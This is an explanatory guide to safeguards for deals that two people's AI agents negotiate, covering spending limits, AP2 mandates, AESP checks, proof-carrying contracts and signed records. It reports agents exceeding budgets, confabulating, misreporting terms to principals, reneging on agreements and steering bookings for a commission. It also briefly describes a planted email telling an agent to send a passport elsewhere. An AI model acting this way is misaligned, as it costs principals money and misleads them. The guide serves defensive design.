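# Safeguards for deals that two people's AI agents make with each other

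## What can go wrong when two agents make a deal

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that runs a chatbot, inside software that lets it act as well as write. It plans a step, carries it out with its tools, reads the result and goes on to the next step. It can search listings, bargain with a seller and pay. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its *principal*. When buyer and seller both send agents, the two principals may learn of a deal only after their agents have made it.

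Suppose Ana rents out a camper van, and Ben wants one for a long weekend. Their agents exchange messages and settle on "Friday to Monday, $420". The *terms* are those words plus anything else the agents agree on, such as insurance or cancellation. The deal is *binding* once neither side can drop it without the other's consent or a legal ground. Ben has also set a *limit* of $450 in total. A limit is a rule on what his agent may agree to, and ordinary code outside the agent is meant to enforce it.

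AI agents already negotiate for one side in some deals. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite Walmart, where agents from the company Pactum negotiate with human suppliers within set bounds. They regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that people will see only the outcome of most exchanges between agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, observes that agents' offers and acceptances directly fix the terms of the contract. It adds that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could never afford to approach one by one, so a systematic error, like the savings, spreads across all those contracts.

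### Project Deal

Research on bargaining between agents has mostly used imaginary goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real ones. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long classified-ads market for 69 employees who volunteered from its San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions.

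The agents then posted listings in the office chat program, made offers and counteroffers in ordinary language, and closed deals on their own. They never asked their principals for approval or advice along the way.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, with people meeting afterwards to hand over the goods, and nobody knew which one until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

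One buyer arrived at the exchange to find that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The negotiation had gone well, and the board plainly suited his taste, but his agent didn't know he already had one, which he could have told it in a second if anyone had asked.

The other weakness was that Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents, but participants' fairness ratings did not reflect the difference. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, an Opus agent selling a given item got $2.68 more for it on average than a Haiku agent did, and an Opus agent buying it paid $2.45 less. These differences are not small when the median price was $12. In one pair of markets, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that agents chose their own deals, so the estimates may be too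 high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. When participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as the even point, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06.

Participants could see the results of all four markets when they gave those ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price.

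The participants were volunteers trading small things with colleagues, and Anthropic treats the exercise as a pilot. It states in a footnote that the set-up, which had no human sign-off, does not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.

### One van, eight failures

Each variation below starts from Ben's hire of Ana's van and changes one thing.

**Mismatched terms.** Ana's and Ben's agents both confirm that the van is due back on "Monday" and end the conversation without setting an hour. Ana's agent has the return time as 10:00, because another customer collects the van at noon, while Ben's agent has it as 18:00. Reid and colleagues describe this as a miscommunication at a cross-organisation handoff, in which the receiving agent acts on a different interpretation from the sender's. They class it as a silent failure because each agent carries on with its own reading.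 Standard forms reduce the problem but do not remove it. Two organisations can mean different things by a field labelled "deadline", and no software will report an error because the entry is valid.

**Lost instruction.** Ben told his agent at the start that his dog was coming. Many messages later, the agent agrees to a van that does not allow pets. Both agents have the same version of the deal, but it leaves out the dog. LLM agents can lose track of earlier context in a long exchange, and they also lose details when one system hands a task to another. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on without a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes its usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

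Some wishes never reach the agent, as with the snowboard. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, measured how much an agent learns about a person's preferences from a five-minute chat. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The market fell short mostly because of what the agents did not know about the people they represented, and much less because of how they traded.

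**Exceeded authority.** Ben's limit is $450, so the code that enforces it approves the hire at $420. Ana's agent then offers insurance for $60, and Ben's agent accepts, which brings the total to $480. Reid and colleagues use the term *unsanctioned transaction* for a deal that an agent makes with another organisation without its principal's authorisation. In their example, a company lets a procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its own system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the beginning, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the company is left with the marketplace's dispute process. A company can quietly fix an internal mistake, but here the supplier may already have allocated or shipped the stock.

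A limit is weaker still if it exists only as an instruction to the agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, in simulated haggling over real products. The buyer agents had instructions to accept only prices within their budget, but some went over it, and some seller agents sold below cost. Those models are old now and the rates will have changed, but an agent may still fail to follow such an instruction.

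**False report.** The agents agree that cancelling costs 50% of the price. Ben's agent tells Ben that cancellation is free. He cancels on Thursday and owes $210. Ana's side had the right terms throughout, and the only error was in what Ben's agent told him. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists confabulation, or presenting invented details as fact, among the faults that agents still have. In a harmless example from Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home.

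**Missing agreement.** Ben's agent sends its acceptance and marks the van as booked, but the message never arrives. Ana's agent treats the offer as one that nobody accepted, which is ordinary, and rents the van to someone else. Simulations can hide this problem because the experimenter decides when a deal exists. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a separate model read the conversation after every round and decided whether the buyer had accepted, but Ana and Ben have no third party to do this.

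**Poor bargain.** A van much like Ana's was available for $340. Ben's agent paid $80 more, well within the limit, and every term is correct. The cause may be a weak model, as in Project Deal, but a generous limit can also contribute. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with large budgets settled early, while those with tight budgets got bigger discounts on the same products. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of agents' loyalty to their principals, points out that an agent can keep every secret and still give way on price under pressure. It can also weaken its principal's position just by remarking that she seems keen to complete the sale.

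**Faulty execution.** The terms are right and both agents understand them correctly, but after the agents have finished, the payment system charges Ben's card twice, taking $840 from his account.

**Unauthorised counterparty.** Ana withdraws the van on Wednesday because the brakes need work, but her agent, still following Tuesday's instructions, hires it out to Ben on Thursday. For Ana this is an unsanctioned transaction, which Reid and colleagues say can happen when a principal revokes a permission and the agent does not learn of it in time. Ben now has a promise from an agent that no longer had the authority to make it, and no limit on his own agent would have caught the problem.

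The Gradient Institute's framework assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and it does not directly analyse dealings between consumers. It would cover the van deal if Ana were a hire company. Its definitions still apply well enough to two private people, because they depend on how each agent read a message and what each principal had allowed. Its remedies apply less well, because several of them rely on a marketplace or a standing agreement with rules that bind both sides, and Ana and Ben may have neither.

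### Why a safeguard should not wait for an agent's alarm

Instructing each agent to stop and ask when something looks wrong is an easy precaution, and Reid and colleagues include requests for clarification among their recommended controls. But an agent can flag a problem only if it has a fact that conflicts with the deal, and in the van example it often doesn't have that fact.

| Failure | Fact that would expose it | Where the fact is | How it comes to light |
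|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched terms | The two return times differ | One time with each agent | Ana's next customer waits at noon |
| Lost instruction | Ben is bringing a dog | Early in Ben's talk with his agent | Ben arrives with the dog |
| Exceeded authority | The total is $480 | With Ben's agent | Ben reads his card statement |
| False report | The cancellation fee is 50% | In the terms Ben's agent holds | Ben cancels and gets a bill |
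| Missing agreement | Nobody acknowledged the acceptance | With Ben's agent | Ben finds no van on Friday |
| Poor bargain | A like van costs $340 | In a listing that neither agent opened | Possibly never |
| Faulty execution | The card shows two charges | In the payment system | Ben reads his card statement |
| Unauthorised counterparty | Ana has withdrawn the van | With Ana | Ana sees the booking, or Ben turns up |

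Neither agent alone has the information it would need to catch mismatched terms, a poor bargain, a double charge or a withdrawn van. If Ben asked his agent whether everything was in order, it would say yes, which would be correct according to its own records. A more capable model would help only to the extent that it looked for facts outside the conversation.

The remaining cases look more hopeful because Ben's agent has the fact that would reveal the problem. But the same system that just overlooked that fact would have to recognise its significance. Agents do not seem to be good at catching such errors, whether their own or each other's. In an experiment by Barrak, cited by Reid and colleagues, one agent planned a task, another carried it out and another criticised the result. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier mistakes. Reid and colleagues also cite a comparison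 of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. So Ana's agent is a doubtful check on Ben's agent's work, particularly if both run on the same model, as all the agents in Project Deal's real market did.

A false belief can also survive direct correction. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the contents, while people kept telling them the list did not exist.

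Those agents at least had the same goal. Ana's agent is not working for Ben, so it has no reason to tell him that he could get a similar van for $340 or that he seems to have forgotten about his dog. Limits, signed records of the terms, confirmation by both people and reconciliation of the two sides' records apply to every deal, whether or not either agent has noticed anything odd, so they do not depend on Ana's agent speaking up.

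## Setting spending and authority limits beforehand

Limits work only if Ben thinks of the right rules before his agent sends its first message, and a limit of "$450 in total" leaves much unspecified.

### What to limit

The simplest rule is a cap per deal. With a cap of $450, the program refuses a van hire at $480 with insurance included. But if Ben's agent books the van for $420 and buys the $60 insurance an hour later, each purchase is under $450 and the program allows both. The cap works as Ben intended only if the program keeps a running total. He would then have $30 left after the hire, and the program would refuse the insurance.

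A cap per period keeps such a total over a day, a week or a month, and also limits repeated purchases. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents that spend from a wallet, points out that an agent can pay twice for the same filing and still value the company correctly. Each payment might be well under any sensible cap per deal. Ben should make the period match the errand. If the cap resets each calendar month, his agent could spend $420 on the 31st and have a fresh $450 the next morning.

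An agent's authority should also expire. Ben needs a van for only one weekend, so a permission that is still valid in the autumn can only do harm.

A list of permitted counterparties stops payments to strangers. It suits a company with twenty approved suppliers better than it suits Ben, who doesn't know in advance who has a van to rent, but he could limit his agent to owners whose identity a hire platform has verified. Such lists can undermine spending caps if each payee has its own cap and there is no overall ceiling. The payments company Dakota explains in the documentation for its beta service that every new payee then adds a new budget. With a cap of $450 for each of ten van owners, Ben would have authorised $4,500. Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the rule also limits total spending or the number of payments.

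Ben can also restrict the kind of purchase, for example to camper vans and their insurance. The category has to be narrow to be useful, because "sports equipment" would have allowed the second snowboard in Project Deal.

People are most likely to forget limits on terms other than price. Ben could require that the van allows pets, that it is due back no earlier than 18:00 on Monday, and that cancelling costs at most a quarter of the price. Whether he can bring his dog then no longer depends on what the agent remembers from the start of a long conversation. However, the program needs a field it can compare, such as "pets: yes", and can't use a friendly remark about dogs in the middle of a chat. Ana needs limits too, such as a lowest price, the dates when the van is free and a return time of 10:00.

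### Why ordinary code does the checking

Ben could put all these rules in his agent's instructions instead, but some of Zhu and colleagues' buyer agents overspent with budgets set that way. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and Ben's agent also reads whatever Ana's agent writes, including anything meant to persuade it to exceed its limit. A line of code that compares 480 with 450 gives the same answer every time. AP2's *Agent Authorization*, part of the documentation for a payment protocol described below, states that even well-behaved agents need tighter constraints than people because their output is unpredictable.

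Credit cards already have spending limits set beforehand. In a hypothetical case from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an agent tries to buy its principal a $24 million book. The card company declines the payment because the price exceeds her credit limit, so nobody has to recognise the purchase as absurd. The shop's software returns an error, and the agent reports that it failed to buy the book. Ben's card has a credit limit too, but a limit high enough for his ordinary spending won't block a $480 payment for a van.

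Moving the check outside the agent helps only if the agent cannot bypass it. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) sets out a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency and states that its guarantee no longer holds if the agent can reach the keys that sign payments. Ben would be making the equivalent mistake if he gave his agent the card number and then installed a program to supervise it.

Wang adds two requirements for any payment system. The program must read the amount and the recipient from the payment itself, because an agent that has made a mistake may also describe the payment wrongly. The limits and the running total must also be stored where the agent cannot edit them.

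### Checking at the moment of commitment

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical server purchase that went wrong because the agent checked its spending limit only at the start. It was still relying on the $20,000 limit it had read then, although the company's system already held the corrected limit of $10,000.

Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay, a retry or a change of context. They add that a permission change in the middle of a long task must interrupt the agents working on it. In a negotiation, the actions to check are those that commit the principal, namely making an offer that the other side can accept, accepting an offer, and paying. The program should therefore read the current limit and the current total at the moment of each such action, and release the message only if both allow it. An earlier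 check can save the agent from pursuing a hopeless deal, but it can't replace the check at the moment of commitment.

Even a check at the right moment can fail when two deals arrive together. Suppose Ben's agent accepts Ana's offer of $420 and another owner Carla's offer of $400 within the same second. The program checks Ben's spending, finds none, and approves the deal for Ana's van. It checks again before approving Carla's, but still finds no spending because no payment has gone through, so it approves that deal too and Ben ends up with two vans and owes $820.

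The remedy is for the program to check the remaining budget and reserve the $420 in a single step, without handling any other request in between. Only $30 then remains, so the program refuses Carla's $400 request. Wang builds this into AESP and keeps the money reserved once the agent holds a signed payment, even an unsent one, because the agent could still send it. Dakota similarly counts each scheduled payment against the budget for the period in which it is due.

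An unanswered offer should tie up money for the same reason. If Ben's agent has offered Ana $420, that sum stays reserved until she declines or the offer lapses, so every offer needs an expiry time. His agent can still haggle with five owners at once, as long as it makes a binding offer to only one of them. Ana has to reserve the van itself, because a cap on money won't stop her agent from offering the same weekend to two renters.

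The problem grows with the number of agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of a company with fifty purchasing agents, each allowed orders of up to $50,000, where the company can tolerate $250,000 of unprotected exposure in a day. One event prompts all fifty to buy at once. Each order is within its agent's limit, but together they exceed the company's limit by a factor of 2.4. The proposed system records each order's possible remaining loss in one shared ledger and refuses any order that would take the total over the limit.

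### AP2: limits that the other side can check

So far Ben's program has worked only for Ben, but Ana and the card company might also want to know that his agent is allowed to make this purchase. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets sign-in standards, notes that today's payment infrastructure is designed for a human to be present at the checkout. In place of that human, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a *mandate*, a signed, machine-readable statement of what a principal allows an agent to do.

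AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company may fill several of them.

| Role | In the van hire | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Ben's agent | Finds the van, puts the purchase together and presents the mandates |
| Trusted surface | A screen in Ben's banking app | Shows Ben what he is authorising and obtains his consent |
| Merchant | Ana's booking software | Signs the details of the purchase and checks them against Ben's limits on what to buy |
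| Credential provider | Ben's card issuer | Checks his limits on payment before it releases a payment credential |
| Merchant payment processor | Ana's card processor | Checks that the credential is for this purchase, then handles the payment |

The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, not a language model. The merchant and the payment companies may use language models to communicate, but they must do all their checking in ordinary code.

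If Ben wants his agent to buy without asking him again, the process runs as follows.

1. The agent drafts two *open* mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. Each contains constraints, and each names the agent's own cryptographic key so that no other agent can use it.
2. The trusted surface shows Ben the drafts. He approves them, and they receive a digital signature that the other companies trust.
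3. The agent finds a van and settles the details. Ana's software returns a signed description of the exact purchase, which AP2 calls the checkout.
4. The agent creates two *closed* mandates for this purchase and signs them with its key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, which is a short code computed from the document. If anyone changes the price or the dates, the hash no longer matches.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to Ben's card issuer. The issuer compares the payment with each constraint and, if all of them hold, releases the payment credential.
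6. Ana's software receives the credential with the checkout mandates. It recomputes the hash, tests the purchase against Ben's constraints and passes the payment to the processor.
7. Ana's software and the processor return signed receipts, whether they accepted or refused. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

Ben can also approve the finished purchase himself by authorising the closed mandates directly. The mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

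AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the constraints on payment, including a range for the amount, permitted payees, permitted cards or accounts, and a window of dates. A separate budget constraint covers the total of repeated payments under one mandate, and a recurrence constraint controls how often they may happen. Ben needs the budget constraint to catch the $60 insurance, because the amount range applies to each payment separately. According to AP2's current documentation, the open payment mandate, with his $450 ceiling, goes to the payment companies, while Ana's side needs only the final amount. Keeping the ceiling private helps Ben, because a seller who knew it could ask for the full $450.

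The specification also allows new kinds of constraint, so someone could define one for pets by supplying a format and an exact method of evaluating it. AP2 requires software to treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed. If Ana's software doesn't recognize the pets constraint, Ben's agent can't book her van without going back to him, even if she allows dogs. This is safer than ignoring the constraint, though Ben could miss out on a suitable van.

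The description of the amount range specifies whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company writes Ben's $450 cap as 450 and another reads that as cents, his agent can spend only $4.50. If the cap is written as 45000 cents and read as dollars, it becomes $45,000. Anyone setting up such a system should test one payment just under the cap and one just over it before relying on it.

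AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandate lasts one hour. For the server purchase, the task could take several days. A mandate signed for $20,000 on the first day would still have that limit on the last day, even if the company had since changed it in its own system. It would be safer for the agent to negotiate without a mandate and obtain one at the current limit when the terms are ready.

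AP2's rule against reuse also has a weakness, because it relies on the shopping agent to comply, and the same specification treats that agent as a potential attacker. After an agent has presented an open mandate, the rule forbids it to present another until it receives a rejection, so that it cannot approve several purchases on one authorisation. If Ben's agent shows the same permission to both Ana and Carla, Ana's software cannot detect this. Ben's card issuer can, provided both payments go through it and it keeps count, so the issuer is better placed to enforce the rule.

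As of October 2026, version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) appears to be the newest. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving up ownership of the protocol. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* reported in April 2026 that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would review and develop it further, so details may change. In early 2026, Mao, Wang and colleagues called AP2 a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation in *SoK*, their survey of security in commerce between agents. They rated the Machine Payments Protocol, by the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, as the most mature of the protocols they compared, and it was already in live use.

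### AESP: eight checks and a person for the exceptions

AP2 defines what a mandate can contain but leaves Ben to decide what to put in it. Wang's AESP, short for Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, comes with a fixed sequence of checks. Before an agent can pay, the program asks:

1. Is the amount within the cap per transaction?
2. Is the time within permitted hours?
3. Is the recipient's address on the permitted list?
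4. Is the blockchain on the permitted list?
5. Is the method of payment or other operation on the permitted list?
6. If the principal wants to review the first payment under this policy, has an earlier payment already succeeded?
7. Will enough money remain in the account afterwards?
8. Does the total, including reserved sums, stay within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets?

The payment goes ahead automatically if every check passes; otherwise, the principal gets a request on their own device to approve or refuse it. Ben would therefore get a request on his phone about the $480 van, and he might well approve it. Raising a budget requires a fingerprint or face scan, so that an agent can't raise its own.

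A principal may have several policies at once, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. This lets a company set different limits for different suppliers, but it also means a payment that one policy forbids can go through under a more generous one. If Ben still has a policy from last summer that allows $800 for travel, the $480 payment for the van will go through even if his new policy forbids it. This is another reason to give every policy an expiry date.

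Wang also writes that the checks cannot stop a burst of payments from using up the rest of a day's budget within seconds of the permitted hours beginning. The principal can freeze an agent at any time, but freezing does not recall a payment the agent has already signed and sent.

The code is public and comes with 208 software tests, which give some assurance that the parts work as programmed. More ambitiously, Wang hypothesises that the checks will block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions, stop or escalate at most 5% of legitimate ones, and add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical transaction. Wang includes a plan for testing these hypotheses. Mao and colleagues list AESP as a proposal, not a system in use.

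### Proof-carrying contracts: a proof before each action

Each of AESP's checks is a comparison that a program can make immediately, but some rules are harder to reduce to a list of permitted actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that the principal state what must remain true and that the agent attach to every request a mathematical proof that the action keeps it true. A program called the Airlock works out what needs proving, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Nobody has to trust the agent, because the Airlock can easily check a proof even when it was hard for the agent to find.

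In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits commitments to €2,000 including fees, allows the family's passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a language model that both sides chose when they signed.

The agency's agent first tries to book a partner hotel for €260, because the hotel pays a commission. The booking does not go through, because the hotel has no rating yet and there can be no valid proof without one. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5, because the system records the first answer. It then finds a hotel rated 8, proves that €900 fits the budget, and books it. Later it reads a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address. The Airlock rejects that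 request too, without having to recognise the email as an attack.

The program had no information about the agent's conflict of interest. If the partner hotel had scored 7, the booking would have gone through, including the commission. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix a contract with the wrong terms, and that writing a contract takes substantial work. They suggest reviewed templates for common purchases.

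The published work includes code and a version of the proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. This is good evidence that the limits hold if the assumptions do. One assumption is that the software describes the outside world accurately. If a booking tool reports a fee of zero and the hotel charges €50, the budget will be off by €50 even though the proof is correct. The work so far covers only one agent under one contract, and it is still unclear how often an agent would give up an acceptable deal because it could not find the proof in time.

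### What limits catch and what they cost

For the van, a simple program that keeps a running total is enough. If it reserves money and checks the limits when the agent commits to a deal, it catches the agent exceeding its authority whenever it can compare the deal with the limit. It catches a forgotten wish only if Ben had already set that wish as a limit, as he did with the dog.

A spending cap makes other failures less expensive. If a similar van costs $340, a $450 cap means that Ben can overpay by at most $110. Whether the cap stops a double charge depends on what enforces it. If Ben's card issuer enforces a $450 total, it refuses the second payment of $420. If the only check is a program between Ben's agent and Ana's, that program finishes before the payment system charges him twice, and Ben is out $840 until he gets a refund. A cap also limits what he loses if he pays for a van that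 Ana had already withdrawn, but he still has no van on Friday.

Limits do little about misunderstandings and bad information. If Ben never set a limit on the return time, the program will approve "Monday" whether that means 10:00 or 18:00. Unless he capped the cancellation fee, it will approve a 50% fee even if his agent later tells him cancellation is free. If his acceptance never reaches Ana, the program may keep reserving $420 for a hire that doesn't exist. A list of permitted payees can show that Ben may pay Ana, but not that her agent still has her permission. If a deal over the limit gets through, Ben's settings may not decide whether he legally has to honour it.

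A single cap takes a minute to set. The fuller list of limits for the van might take Ben ten minutes, which is reasonable for a $420 hire but too long for a $12 book. A company can use the same limits for thousands of purchases, but someone has to update them as prices and suppliers change.

The less visible drawback of a cap is that the program refuses some good deals. If Ana offers the van with insurance included for $455, a $450 cap blocks it, although the same hire and insurance cost $480 separately. Lowering the cap to $400 cuts the most Ben can overpay to $60 and may win him a bigger discount, as tight budgets did in Zhu and colleagues' tests. But if the $340 van has gone, he also loses Ana's at $420, which he would have been happy to pay. Sending near misses to Ben for a decision recovers some of these deals but interrupts him. If the program doesn't do this, the cap should be the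 most he would pay, including every extra he expects to need.

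## Recording the terms in one document both sides sign

Ben's limits apply to the deal as his own side understands it, so they can't show whether Ana's agent understands it differently. To find out, the two agents can put the terms in a *signed record*, which is one exact version of a single document that both sides digitally sign.

### From a conversation to a record

Making a signed record takes six steps:

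1. The agents agree on a list of fields and a written meaning for each. They would usually take both from a standard form.
2. They fill in every field. A blank means there is no deal yet.
3. Ordinary code computes the hash of the whole document, including the meanings of the fields.
4. Each side signs that hash with its own key.
5. Ordinary code sends the document and both signatures to Ana and Ben, so neither has to rely on an agent's summary.
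6. If anyone changes anything, the result is a new document with a new hash, and all earlier signatures and approvals are void.

For the van, "Friday to Monday, $420" might become this:

| Field | Meaning | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Earliest time Ben can pick up the keys at Ana's address, local time | Friday 4 June 2027, 16:00 |
| Return | Latest time Ben can hand back the keys at Ana's address, local time | Monday 7 June 2027, 10:00 |
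| Total price | Everything Ben pays for the hire, including insurance, taxes and fees | 420.00 US dollars |
| Insurance | Cover included in the total price | Injury and damage to others; no cover for the van itself |
| Dogs | Number of dogs that may travel in the van | 1 |
| Cancellation | What Ben owes if he cancels before collection | 210.00 US dollars |

Some failures show up while the agents are still filling in the form. "Monday" is not a valid return time, so they have to name an hour, and one proposes 10:00 while the other proposes 18:00. They may settle on 10:00, as above, or find that no time suits both principals. Either way, Ana and Ben know days before the next customer arrives at noon. The form also requires a total price, so the agents have to add the $60 insurance to the $420, and the program that enforces Ben's limit then compares $480 with $450.

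The dog is a harder case because, although a field for dogs prompts Ben's agent to look for the answer, an agent that has lost the instruction may enter 0. Both sides then agree on a complete but incorrect record, and Ben has to notice the error in his copy. If he reads his copy, he will also see the $210 cancellation charge, whatever his agent has told him.

If a deal requires both signatures, Ben's software can't mark the van as booked just because his agent has sent an acceptance. The last signature can still get lost in transit, leaving only one side with a complete record. The form also doesn't protect against a bad deal, since it has no field showing the similar van for $340.

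The sixth step prevents an old approval from covering new terms. Suppose Ben approves the hire at $420 and his agent then adds the insurance, which raises the price to $480. His approval is tied to the hash of the $420 version, so the program treats the $480 version as unapproved.

Fixed fields also make it easier for software to recognise a deal. In an experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), agents bargained in free text, and a program decided whether they had agreed by looking for the word ACCEPT on a line of its own. It counted three of the 30 negotiations as failures. The researchers read those three conversations and found real agreements in two. In one, the agent never used the word, and in the other it put the word on the same line as the terms. The model was small, but the program would have missed the same wording from a better model.

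But an unclear field can cause mistakes of its own. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compared two methods of extracting the final terms from 276 confirmed deals. The methods produced different payment terms for only one deal, where a model had entered the price per unit in the contract's payment field. For 100 units at $12 each, one side might expect a payment of $1,200 and the other $12. The van form therefore defines the total price as everything Ben pays.

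### Having each agent state the terms

Agents can ignore or go back on a deal they have already made. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) gives examples from a game in which two agents divide resources such as stone, wood and gold. In one, an agent proposed a split and its partner agreed, but the first agent then worked out its choice again from scratch, without referring to its proposal. In another, an agent proposed how much stone and gold it would take, its partner accepted, and the agent went back on the offer in its last message.

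One precaution is a *structured acknowledgement*, in which each agent states all the terms in the agreed fields immediately before it commits. *PieArena* (2026), a test of language models in realistic negotiations, used a version of this when models bargained with people. Either side could propose to close by sending a marker and the full terms in a fixed format. The other side then either confirmed by sending the same terms back or reported a misunderstanding by sending a different marker. The system ended the negotiation either way but counted a deal only if the second side confirmed.

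This method is weak because the second agent can copy the first agent's message without checking it. It would be safer for each agent to fill in the form from its own notes before it sees the other's version. Ordinary code can then compare the two forms field by field. If Ana's agent enters 10:00 and Ben's enters 18:00, the code can detect the difference even if neither agent notices it.

People already use a similar method, called read-back, when they pass on important information by voice. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) describes a test of it at three health care organisations. Laboratory staff phoned in critical results and asked the listener to repeat them. In 822 calls, they found and corrected 29 errors (3.5%). Asking for the repetition and hearing it took an average of 12.8 seconds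 per call, or about six minutes of phone time for each error caught. The count excludes any errors that nobody detected.

Pilots make fewer mistakes when they repeat instructions from air traffic control, but controllers do not catch every mistake. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of radio traffic from the Kansas City control centre. Pilots read back nine of 1,169 clearances and instructions (0.77%) incorrectly. Eight of those errors were in radio frequencies, and controllers failed to correct two of the nine. According to a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, field and laboratory studies in the 1990s found more read-back errors as controllers' messages became more complex.

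These rates are a poor guide to how often agents will disagree. Agents exchange text, so they don't mishear each other. Lennertz and colleagues expected text messages to remove read-back errors in aviation, but warned that a controller could still send the wrong clearance and a pilot could still misread the right one. Agents can make both mistakes. An agent can also repeat a sentence exactly and then act on a different reading of it, so exact repetition is weaker evidence of understanding from an agent than from a person on the phone.

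The way read-back fails in practice does carry over to agents. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* (Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues, 2012) lists among aviation's recurring errors a correct read-back followed by the wrong action in the cockpit. Similarly, Ben's agent could state 10:00 and then enter 18:00 in his calendar. Software can prevent this by filling in the calendar directly from the signed record.

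People also skip read-back when it is optional. In the survey of 92 surgical staff by Prabhakar and colleagues, 62% named lack of time as a significant barrier. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* reports that staff treating trauma patients used closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats the order and the sender confirms it, for 111 of 151 medication orders and 13 of 21 blood orders. For agents, a program can withhold a signature until both sides have stated the terms.

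### What a signature proves

If both signatures are valid, Ana and Ben know that whoever held each side's key signed exactly this text, so neither can later substitute a different version.

A valid signature does not prove that the signer had authority or that the contents are true. After Ana withdraws the van, her agent's signature will still pass every test. The record may also list insurance even though Ana's policy lapsed last month.

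It also doesn't prove that both sides mean the same thing by the terms. Suppose the form has a field called "Hire period", and both agents enter "until Monday". Ana's agent takes this to mean that the van comes back on Monday morning, while Ben's agent takes it to include Monday. Both sign and the hashes match, but when Ana's next customer arrives at noon on Monday, the van isn't there. The signatures may make the argument worse, because each principal has a document that seems to support them.

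A structured acknowledgement would not reveal the problem either if each agent just repeated "until Monday". The form must require a date and an hour, and define what must happen by then. 10:00 could mean when Ben arrives or when Ana has finished inspecting the van. The hash should also cover the definitions of the fields, because otherwise the two sides could sign the same entries while using different editions of the form.

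### The Legal Context Protocol: recording the seller's terms

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is a standard for recording which terms applied to an agent's purchase. The American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger oversee it. Version 1.4 is available as a draft on the LCP website. LCP mainly covers terms that a seller publishes, such as a hire company's standard conditions.

Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only that the seller put a small file at a fixed address on its website, containing a link to the terms as a downloadable document. A seller whose terms are private can state in the file that it will supply them at the time of the transaction. The higher levels are optional. Level 2 adds a hash of the terms, Level 3 adds the buyer's signature, and Level 4 adds arrangements for disputes and returns.

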